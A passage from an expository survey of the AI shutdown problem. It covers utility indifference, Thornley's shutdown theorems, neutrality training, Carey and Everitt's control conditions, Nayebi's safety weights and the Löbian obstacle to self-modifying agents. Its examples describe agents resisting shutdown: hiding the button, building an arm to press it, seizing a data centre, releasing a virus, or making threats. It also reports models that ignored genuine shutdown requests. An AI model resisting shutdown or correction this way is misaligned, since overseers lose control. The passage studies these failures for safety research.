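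Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug", though possibly an undesirable one. Soares and colleagues wrote that Armstrong's version does preserve shutdown behaviour in new subsystems, but Armstrong was less sure and thought a small tweak might be necessary. Such an agent may also dismantle its own button if it needs the parts, because it has no reason to protect the button.

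Designers sometimes want an AI system to act as if an event can't happen. Armstrong suggests a system that only answers questions and passes each answer through a device with a tiny chance of erasing it. If the system values every world as if the device had erased the answer, it has no motive to influence people through its answers. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) treats indifference as a class of methods for controlling an agent, for example by safely changing its reward or policy.

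### Fixed weights and imagined interventions

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article, surveys several attempts to deal with a button that the agent can influence. One is to ignore the real probability of a press and give the two cases fixed weights, such as

$$0.75\,\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]+0.25\,\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a].$$

The construction agent would now write its stopping code. With the code, the project scores $0.75\times9.99=7.49$. Without it, the score is $7.5-250=-242.5$.

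But the agent can still choose which worlds belong to which case. In Arbital's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. If $U_N$ counts a strike as −100 and $U_S$ ignores it, the score without the commitment is $0.75\times(-99)=-74.25$. With the commitment, there are no strikes in the worlds where the button isn't pressed, so the score is 0. The agent therefore prefers the commitment, even though it makes the asteroid no less likely to hit.

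Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered weighting by the true probability of a press, while not letting the agent count its own effect on that probability as a benefit. The agent would have to find an action that is best under the weight it produces, and sometimes there may be no such action. In the asteroid case, each plan for the button changes the probability of a press, and the new probability favors a different plan.

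The fuller proposal changes what "given no press" means. The agent imagines someone outside setting the button to pressed or unpressed, which cuts the button's connection to whatever would normally cause a press. The asteroid's chance of striking stays at 99% in both imagined cases, so tying the button to the asteroid achieves nothing. Similarly, the coin is worth 5 with or without the arm.

The drawback is that the agent ignores what a real button press would reveal about its cause. Suppose people press the button mainly when the building is on fire. When the agent imagines a press, it treats a fire as no more likely than on any other day, so it prepares for a shutdown without a fire. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might assign the actual world a probability of nearly zero and misbehave as a result.

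Armstrong and Laurent Orseau proved positive results about the narrower problem of letting an operator interrupt a learning system without the system learning to avoid interruptions. According to Arbital, the standard method Q-learning already has this property. It estimates a situation's value from the best action available there, so an interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Journalists reported this as a solution to the off-switch problem, which Orseau and Armstrong hadn't claimed. As Arbital points out, the result relies on the learner being unable to represent the possibility of an interruption, and a more capable system would probably understand that it could be interrupted.

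Other constructions are meant to apply more broadly. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designs a safety layer for utility-maximising agents of any ability and proves that it works as intended in a detailed model. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without penalty.

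A commenter on the Arbital article questions the whole approach. The original hope was for a system with enough intellectual humility to accept correction because it might be wrong. The commenter argues that indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking that humility. Soares and colleagues had expressed the same hope in their paper, but said that nobody was close to formalising it.

### Indifference and sensible bets

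Repairs to utility indifference keep leading to strange gambles for a general reason. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent with utility function $U_N$ can satisfy two conditions in every situation without having circular preferences. The indifference condition requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it is better both given a press of the shutdown button and given no press. The betting condition requires the agent to prefer the action with the higher expected utility when two actions make a press equally likely.

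The proof uses a war between Northland and Southland, whose result stands in for the button. The agent sends a courier to one country with a bet on the winner. The courier also talks the local king into surrendering, so the country he visits wins only one time in ten. The courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
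|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the courier's destination is fixed, the betting condition requires preferring a bet against the country he visits, which is worth 0.8, to a bet on it, which is worth 0.1. But the indifference condition requires preferring to send a bet on Southland to Southland rather than Northland, because that pays 0.1 more whoever wins, and likewise to send a bet on Northland to Northland. These four preferences form a cycle, like those of the traveller who keeps flying between Memphis, New York and Chicago.

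Soares and colleagues' agent has to make bad bets because it satisfies the indifference condition. It would accept a bet that creates a single paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even if somebody will almost certainly press it. It would accept even when the bet can't affect the button, for instance because the bet stays in a sealed container until long after the button matters.

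A commenter on the proof thought that designers should be willing to give up the betting condition. Suppose an AI system has the task of making people more intelligent, and earlier results count for more. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that raises intelligence and makes everybody love the system and never want to shut it down. Both plans make a press of the shutdown button very unlikely, and the virus works sooner, so the betting condition favors the virus. The condition depends on how likely a press is, not on how the system made it unlikely.

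The same commenter proposed combining fixed weights with Olah and Taylor's imagined interventions. This agent would have no use for the mechanical arm and would write the stopping code for its machinery. But if $U_S$ ignored paperclips, the agent would still accept the bet that risks a million of them. The commenter conceded that no utility function seems to describe this agent, and left open whether it would keep its decision rule if it could rewrite itself.

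## Later shutdown theorems and the choice of which assumption to drop

The courier proof shows that an agent without circular preferences can't satisfy both the indifference condition and the betting condition in every situation, so designers have to choose between them. Other shutdown theorems have more conditions, which together imply that an agent will interfere with its shutdown button. An agent that leaves the button alone must therefore violate at least one of them. Thornley (2024) proved three theorems of this kind in *The shutdown problem*. For each condition, he asked whether anyone could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent under control.

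### Three theorems about a shutdown button

In the First Theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. The agent reliably tries to prevent a press if it prefers staying on to shutting down, and to cause one if it prefers shutting down. The proof uses the first six conditions below; only the later theorems assume completeness. A lottery here is a set of possible futures with a probability for each.

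| Condition | What it requires | What dropping it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available. | Armstrong's utility indifference drops it, with the defects already described. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts its own next choice and plans accordingly. | The agent can't think even one step ahead. |
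| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. | No clear benefit for shutdown. |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it. | No clear benefit for shutdown. |
| Better Chances | An agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. | The agent can't act sensibly under uncertainty. |
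| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | If two futures differ only in whether the agent tried to tamper with the button, it ranks them equally. | The agent dislikes tampering, but perhaps not strongly or generally enough. |
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. | Thornley's own proposal. |

In a simple version of the argument, an agent discovers facts. To be useful, it must prefer a long run in which it discovers two facts, $L_2$, to an equally long run in which it discovers one, $L_1$. Let $S$ be a short run that ends when somebody presses the button. If the agent is indifferent between $S$ and $L_1$, it must prefer $L_2$ to $S$, because it prefers $L_2$ to $L_1$. If it is indifferent between $S$ and $L_2$, it must prefer $S$ to $L_1$. So if its preferences are complete, it must prefer one run to the other in at least one of these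 comparisons.

Such a preference is enough to make the agent interfere with the button. Suppose the agent prefers $L_2$ to $S$, and the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent does nothing and a 10% chance if the agent hides it. Hiding the button raises the chance of $L_2$ from 50% to 90%, so by Better Chances the agent hides it. An agent that preferred $S$ would try to get the button pressed.

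Exact ties become rarer as the number of possible futures grows. Thornley considers short and long runs in which the agent discovers zero to five facts, which gives 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 pairs. This illustrates the Second Theorem. Like the count of reward functions in the power-seeking theorems, this count doesn't measure how often a real agent would face each pair.

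Interfering with the button takes time and effort, so an agent might not think it worthwhile. The Third Theorem shows that a patient enough agent can still prefer to interfere. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and that an extra idle step is worth nothing to it. Then it would rather spend the whole first step preventing shutdown and discover 101 facts at the second than discover 50 at the first and shut down. More patient agents would give up even more to prevent shutdown. Thornley concludes that there is a trade-off between making an agent useful and keeping it from resisting shutdown, because an agent with little patience isn't much use.

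### An agent that objects to tampering

Thornley doubts that designers could rely on the seemingly obvious solution of dropping Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and training the agent to dislike interfering with the button. An agent that has learned not to block a person's way to the button might still build a decoy button, make threats or get another agent to do the blocking. Its aversion might also be real but too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity to interfere.

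Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down. The request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, so an agent that cares at all about what people want has two reasons to comply. Thornley's model contains no request and so includes neither reason. Thorstad grants that training an agent to do everything people want may be hard, but argues that this difficulty is far from enough to show that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

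This is a good objection to using the theorem as evidence that catastrophe is likely. It is less helpful to a designer who wants a guarantee, because an agent that knows it would obey a request to stop has a reason to hide whatever would prompt one, unless it also objects to that kind of concealment.

Current models usually comply with shutdown requests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted such requests into records of software tasks and presented the records to seven models. The models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in three settings, though one model reached 11.7% in one of them. Some continued even after checking a digital signature that proved the request was genuine, and gave unfinished work as their reason.

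### Indifference and gaps

Thornley's first look at the conditions found none that clearly passed both of his tests. He chose completeness for closer study.

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because its preferences have a gap. If it is indifferent, any improvement to one option makes it prefer that option, but if there is a gap, some improvements may not. For example, someone offered either of two identical envelopes containing €20 each is indifferent, and would prefer one if it held an extra euro. The same person may have a gap in their preferences between becoming a nurse and becoming a carpenter, and still be unable to choose if nurses earned an extra euro a year.

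The proof about $S$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ depends on completeness to rule out preferential gaps. An agent with such gaps can prefer $L_2$ to $L_1$ while having no preference between $S$ and either of them.

Others might exploit such an agent by getting it to swap $L_2$ for $S$ and then $S$ for $L_1$, which would leave it with something worse than it started with. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but a designer only needs the agent to do it. The proposal therefore gives up one condition of ideal rationality and instead requires training the agent to stick to its plans.

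### Preferences only between futures of the same length

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences between many futures of the same length but never between futures of different lengths, where length is how long the agent runs before it shuts down. He defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In a fully predictable world, such an agent would pick a length at random and then do as well as it could in the time available.

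Deployed agents rarely know when they will shut down. For them, the important result is one that Thornley proved in 2025. It derives a condition called Neutrality+ from these preferences together with some further conditions. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it for two lotteries $X$ and $Y$ that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths $L$. Let $u(X\mid l)$ be the expected utility of $X$ when the run has length $l$, and let $T(X)$ be the total over all the lengths:

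$$T(X)=\sum_{l\in L}u(X\mid l).$$

The agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ whenever $T(X)$ is greater than $T(Y)$.

An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Without those probabilities, the agent behaves as if it could not affect when it shuts down.

A test question from the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* shows how an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ differs from an ordinary maximiser. A model is summarising a legal case. If it only does the work, it has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can also spend time writing a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser writes it. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ compares the sums of the two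 scores, which are 12 without the script and 8 with it, so it doesn't write the script.

This removes the motive to run for longer, but an agent can have other motives to resist shutdown. Suppose it could take over a second data centre, which would improve its work however long it ran and also make it harder to switch off. Both terms of the sum would go up, so the agent would take over the data centre. The argument that Neutrality+ keeps agents under control therefore requires resistance to leave the agent worse off however long it runs.

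The mechanical arm from the discussion of utility indifference can also reappear. Suppose a coin landing heads is worth 10 in a long run and 2 in a short one, and tails is worth nothing. If the coin and the button are independent, the sum is $5+1=6$. If an arm presses the button exactly when the coin lands tails, every long run has heads and every short run has tails, so the sum is $10+0=10$. The agent therefore builds the arm. It doesn't care how likely each length is, but it can gain by controlling which events occur with each length.

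### The price of neutrality

Thorstad's main complaint about this proposal is that it makes agents less useful. Cullen and colleagues train agents to collect coins on a small grid, where a button delays shutdown. They measure usefulness by the share of the available coins that an agent collects *given the length of its run*. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 100. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to somebody who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. That reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

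Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful". They chose their measure because an agent that maximised expected coins would have to prefer longer runs, which they want to avoid. The two sides still disagree about whether the danger of that preference justifies departing from the ordinary meaning.

### Training an agent not to mind

Can training produce such preferences? Cullen and colleagues place an agent in the same situation many times and give it less reward for lengths it has already chosen often. In round $i$, collecting a coin of value $c$ earns

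$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect at this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. Take $\lambda=0.9$ and two lengths, and suppose the agent chose the short run in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the multiplier is $0.9^2=0.81$ for another short run and $0.9^{-2}\approx1.23$ for a long one. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't simply alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random.

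In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and four colleagues proved that every optimal policy for this reward is perfectly neutral and perfectly useful by their measures, and they tested the method on simple agents. The proof has the same gap as the power-seeking theorems, because it is about optimal policies and real training may not find one. But the gap is easier to examine here, because researchers can train agents with this reward and measure how neutral and useful they are.

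Cullen and colleagues did this with larger neural networks. When there are two lengths to choose between, their neutrality score is 0 if an agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. On grids the agents hadn't seen, those trained with two different algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, compared with 0 for agents trained in the ordinary way. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents.

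The team also fine-tuned language models on written descriptions of choices. The first version of the paper reported a neutrality of 0.96, but the team later found that some of its language-model results were partly due to the order of the options. It repeated the experiments with four larger models and shuffled the options. Neutrality was then between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with less than 0.06 after ordinary fine-tuning, and usefulness stayed at 0.99 or above.

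The legal-summary question belongs to a harder test, because in training the models had seen only choices with guaranteed results. Models trained with the new method chose to give something up to influence shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models given ordinary fine-tuning, and 17 to 27 points less often where influencing shutdown brought little benefit. This is encouraging evidence that the training carries over to new kinds of choice. But the theorem requires an agent that never does this, and these models were answering questions about hypothetical shutdowns.

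### Defining control by its results

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from a different question, which is what an agent must do for people to remain in control. Their main example is a chatbot that aims to keep a user talking. It can influence whether the user asks it to stop, and it can open a new window after the user has asked. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

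- Obedience: the agent shuts down, along with any agents it has created, whenever the person asks.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, carrying on would be worse for them.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline of 0.

They prove that such an agent does not harm the person on average. A vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, and an obedient agent complies. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which by caution has a value of at least 0. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, for example by running something that would fail without it.

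They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, which means that the agent's presence remains at least as good for the person as shutdown even if the person's values and behaviour change, provided the change doesn't make them less vigilant. An agent that merely guesses correctly when to stop can lack this property. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. It stops at the right times but would be useless to someone who simply wanted it to obey.

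Utility indifference falls short of this definition because, as already described, the agent may neglect its shutdown equipment or create agents that won't stop. Carey and Everitt add that the agent needn't ensure that people know enough to give the right instruction. Olah and Taylor's imagined interventions solve the problem of disobedient subagents, but still give the agent no reason to keep people informed.

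Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that pursues any goal subject to their three conditions, and it is correct almost by definition. The conditions cover what indifference left out, but applying them directly requires the knowledge of human values that a shutdown button was supposed to make unnecessary, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is really good for the person. As Carey and Everitt point out, designers who could write that down could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user, or penalties for irreversible effects.

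### Ranking safety above the task

Designers can also rank their objectives, so that no amount of success at the task makes up for a loss of safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining such rankings with gaps in preferences. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, keeps preferences complete and uses five separate scores. From most to least important, they reward waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights $\alpha_1>\dots>\alpha_5$. If the task can add or subtract at most $B$, one of the requirements is

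$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, with $B=1$. The first score is $+1$ for waiting and $-1$ for acting without approval, a difference of 20 points after weighting. Waiting leaves the switch intact, and the last three scores together can change the total by at most $12+5+2=19$, so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch intact, tells the truth and has as little irreversible effect as possible. It then does the task as well as those limits allow.

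The guarantee holds even if the person makes mistakes or knows less than the agent, both of which caused trouble in earlier versions of the game. It holds because the agent gets its largest reward for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to derive deference from a robot's uncertainty about what people want, whereas Nayebi writes deference into the objective. In Thornley's terms, this agent is no longer indifferent to tampering with the button. The agent would also defer to someone unfit to oversee it, such as a toddler, so the proof that people benefit on average relies on the conditions of vigilance and caution from Carey and Everitt.

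Thornley's worry about training then becomes a question of how accurately a system can learn the five scores. Nayebi bounds the probability of a failure by a constant times the error. The constant is 3.2 with the weights above if every irreversible step lowers the fourth score by at least half a point before weighting. If the learned total is never off by more than 0.01, and the agent's planning falls short of the best possible by at most 0.01, the bound is 16%. If both errors are 0.1, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information. The abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the *largest* error over all possible histories. A system could be very accurate on average and still badly wrong in a rare situation, such as the first time it finds a new way to get round the switch.

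Over many rounds, the theorem has a further condition that depends on the discount rate $\gamma$. The safety margins, which measure how far the weights exceed their minimum requirements, must be larger than

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5).$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, this is 18 times the sum in brackets, but no margin can be more than twice the largest weight. Together, the requirements on the weights imply that the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below $1/11$. Such an agent counts a reward two steps away at less than a hundredth of its value, so it would be far less patient than Thornley thought a useful agent needs to be.

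## The Löbian obstacle and how it blocks trust in a successor

The shutdown theorems take the agent's program as given. But an agent that can improve itself may rewrite its program or build a replacement, and a good shutdown rule does little good if the replacement lacks it. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked the more basic question of how an agent could justify building a replacement at all. They studied "tiling" agents, which approve of successors that reason and pursue goals as they do, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design fails because of a theorem in logic.

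### Why the agents in the paper use proofs

In a post announcing the paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained why he studied agents that rely on proofs. Small risks add up when an agent rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the agent's goal, the probability that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is only $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. Yudkowsky thought that testing each new version on sample problems would leave a risk of this kind. A proof has no such risk if its axioms are true, so relying on a thousand proofs is no riskier than relying on one. Rewrites also take place inside a computer chip, which is predictable enough for exact reasoning.

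### What a formal system can prove about itself

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one such system. Standard set theory is much stronger, and mathematicians can do nearly all their work in it.

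The logician Kurt Gödel found a way to encode statements and proofs as numbers. "There is a proof of $S$ in the system $T$" then becomes a claim about numbers, which $T$ itself can express. Logicians write it as $\Box S$. A system is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction, such as $0=1$. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states it, is that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. (Inconsistent theories are an exception, because they prove everything.)

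A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives an unsound but consistent system, because Peano arithmetic can't refute that axiom.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines trust between systems. One system trusts another about a statement $S$ if the first proves "if the other system proves $S$, then $S$ is true". A system therefore trusts itself about $S$ if it proves $\Box S\to S$.

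### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system $T$ proves $\Box S\to S$, it also proves $S$. A system can therefore trust itself only about statements that it can already prove. The theorem applies to any system that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Its proof uses three facts about such systems:

- Fact A: if $T$ proves $P$, then $T$ also proves $\Box P$, because it can check the proof.
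- Fact B: $T$ proves $\Box(P\to Q)\to(\Box P\to\Box Q)$. If an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
- Fact C: $T$ proves $\Box P\to\Box\Box P$. This is fact A, proved within $T$.

Gödel's encoding also makes it possible to construct a sentence $L$ that $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box L\to S$. In words, $L$ means "if this sentence has a proof, then $S$ is true". Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box S\to S$. Then $T$ proves each of the following lines:

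1. $L\to(\Box L\to S)$. This is one half of the equivalence that defines $L$.
2. $\Box\big(L\to(\Box L\to S)\big)$. By fact A, $T$ proves that line 1 has a proof.
3. $\Box L\to\Box(\Box L\to S)$. By fact B, if $L$ has a proof, then so does the statement that follows from it.
4. $\Box L\to(\Box\Box L\to\Box S)$. This applies fact B again, to the implication inside the last box.
5. $\Box L\to\Box\Box L$. This is fact C.
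6. $\Box L\to\Box S$. Lines 4 and 5 together show that a proof of $L$ would yield a proof of $S$.
7. $\Box L\to S$. This combines line 6 with the assumption $\Box S\to S$.
8. $L$. Line 7 is the statement that $L$ is equivalent to, so $T$ has now proved $L$.
9. $\Box L$. By fact A, $T$ proves that $L$ has a proof.
10. $S$. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any statement $S$, and the proof doesn't use the system's trust in itself until line 7. If $S$ is $0=1$, then $\Box S\to S$ amounts to "there is no proof of $0=1$", which means that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves $0=1$, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

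### The obstacle

Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir, with the goal of keeping the water below the top of the dam. It uses a design described in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014). An intelligent but untrusted component suggests an action and supplies a proof that it is at least as good as a default. A simple checker verifies the proof, and if the proof fails, the program takes the default action. Here, the default gate setting is known to be safe, and the proof must show, in the system $T$, that the suggested setting is safe too.

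The untrusted component now suggests replacing the whole program with a copy that is identical except that it finds proofs faster. Before approving the copy, the program has to prove that the copy will be safe. By reading the copy's code, it can prove that whenever the copy chooses a setting $b$ other than the default, $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$ holds. What it needs is $\text{Safe}(b)$. The missing step is

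$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)\to\text{Safe}(b)\quad\text{for every setting } b.$$

One possible setting closes every gate during a storm, which would flood the valley. A short calculation in $T$ proves that this is unsafe. If $T$ also proved the missing step for this setting, by Löb's theorem it would prove that closing the gates is safe, and $T$ would be inconsistent. So if $T$ is consistent, it can't prove the missing step for every setting, and the program rejects a harmless improvement.

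$T$ proves that closing the gates is not safe, so if $T$ is consistent, it has no proof that closing them is safe. But $T$ can't prove that it is consistent.

The same problem arises if the program does nothing, because Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as a choice of successor. In an online discussion of the tiling paper, one researcher gave the example of an agent that is offered ten dollars to destroy itself. If the agent can't show that its future decisions will be any good, it has no grounds for refusing the money.

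The program could avoid the problem by predicting what the copy will do in every situation and checking each action separately. But if it can predict all of its successor's decisions, it gains little from having a more intelligent one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

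The old program could also check each of the copy's proofs before the copy acts, since Löb's theorem only blocks trust in proofs that the program hasn't seen. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggests a similar arrangement, in which the second agent may think but not act. Weaver notes that for a self-modifying machine this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. A commenter on the tiling paper proposed requiring every successor to use the same proof checker. This would work as a fixed rule, but the agent could never improve its logic or prove that following the rule serves its goal.

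Loosening the standard for approval can be disastrous. Suppose the program accepts a setting if it is safe *or* if $T$ proves that it is acceptable. In symbols, a setting is acceptable when

$$\text{OK}(b)\leftrightarrow\text{Safe}(b)\ \text{or}\ \Box\,\text{OK}(b).$$

This definition makes $\Box\,\text{OK}(b)\to\text{OK}(b)$ trivially provable, so by Löb's theorem $T$ proves $\text{OK}(b)$ for every setting, including the one that floods the valley.

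### Trust that runs out

Löb's theorem limits a system's trust in itself but allows a stronger system to trust a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be standard set theory, and let $T_1$ be $T_0$ with extra axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. Let $T_2$ add the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, the agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches $T_0$, where this argument no longer justifies any rewrite.

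Starting with a higher $n$ allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. An agent whose system combines all the $T_n$ can approve a successor that uses any $T_n$, but it has to pick a particular $n$, and from then on the number of rewrites is finite. Extending the numbering to infinite ordinals doesn't remove the limit, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

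The agent also loses the ability to prove some theorems at each step. In a puzzle called the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a monster that grows new ones according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any particular height, but it can't prove it for all heights at once. A stronger system, which adds axioms stating that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, can prove the general result. An agent that passes from the stronger system to Peano arithmetic can therefore no longer prove the general result.

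Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Such a machine can't prove that a new version using the same formal system is consistent. It also has trouble showing that a rewrite is strictly better. If its current system were inconsistent, its proof checker could accept a proof of anything and might happen to approve the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the rewrite would do better.

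### A chain of systems with no end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first way around the obstacle uses an endless series of systems in which $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, $T_1$ trusts $T_2$, and so on. The simplest version is inconsistent. The systems' definitions differ only in their numbering, so $T_0$ can show that raising every number by one turns any proof in $T_0$ into a proof in $T_1$. Since $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, it then trusts itself, and Löb's theorem applies.

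To block this argument, they added a condition to each system's axioms. $T_n$ consists of Peano arithmetic and, for every statement $S$, the axiom

$$\psi(n)\to(\Box_{n+1}S\to S),$$

where $\Box_{n+1}S$ means that $T_{n+1}$ proves $S$, and $\psi(n)$ means that the number $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. For any particular $n$, Peano arithmetic can prove $\psi(n)$ by decoding the number and checking, assuming that set theory is consistent. So each system fully trusts the next. But raising all the numbers by one would require a proof of $\psi(n)$ for every $n$ at once, which would show that set theory is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that.

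This definition is circular because each system's axioms refer to the next system. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon describes how to make such definitions rigorous by showing that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies them.

An agent can now approve any number of successors, and they all trust at least Peano arithmetic. But $T_0$ still proves that a contradiction would follow if $\psi(n)$ held for every $n$, so it also proves that some $n$ encodes a contradiction in set theory, which is false if set theory is consistent. Suppose an agent that uses $T_0$ wants a button pressed at some point. It could approve a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory and presses the button when it finds one. $T_0$ proves that the search will succeed, but if set theory is consistent, the program would search forever.

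### The procrastination paradox

Another argument leads to the same failure without any false belief about set theory. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. Each day it can either press the button or leave its code unchanged and face the same choice the next day. It reasons that if it waits, tomorrow it will either press the button or have proved that the button will be pressed later. In both cases the button gets pressed, so it's fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. Yudkowsky and his colleagues call this the procrastination paradox.

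The agent goes wrong when it infers "it will happen" from "tomorrow I will have a proof that it will happen". The reservoir program needed the same inference to approve a harmless copy of itself. An agent that uses only standard set theory can't make this inference, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button today. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as set theory's solution to the procrastination paradox. A good way around the obstacle must let the agent trust its successor enough to allow safe rewrites, but not enough to justify endless delay. They report that versions of the paradox caused problems for two attempts to avoid the obstacle, including one that used probabilities instead of proofs.

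Some readers doubted that this could happen to a real machine, because the paradox requires an infinite future. If the button has to be pressed within 30 days, the agent can't put it off any longer on the last day, so it presses the button, and the earlier delay does no harm. Others replied that a person can see at once that waiting every day will fail, even with unlimited time, so a formal account of good reasoning should also show this. The paradox is more useful as a test of such accounts than as a prediction about machines.

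### Trusting a successor about fewer things

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found an endless chain of systems that prove no falsehoods, again assuming that set theory is consistent. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes the result. The condition $\psi(n)$ is the same as before, but $T_n$ now adds only one axiom to Peano arithmetic:

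$$\psi(n)\to\text{Con}(T_{n+1}),$$

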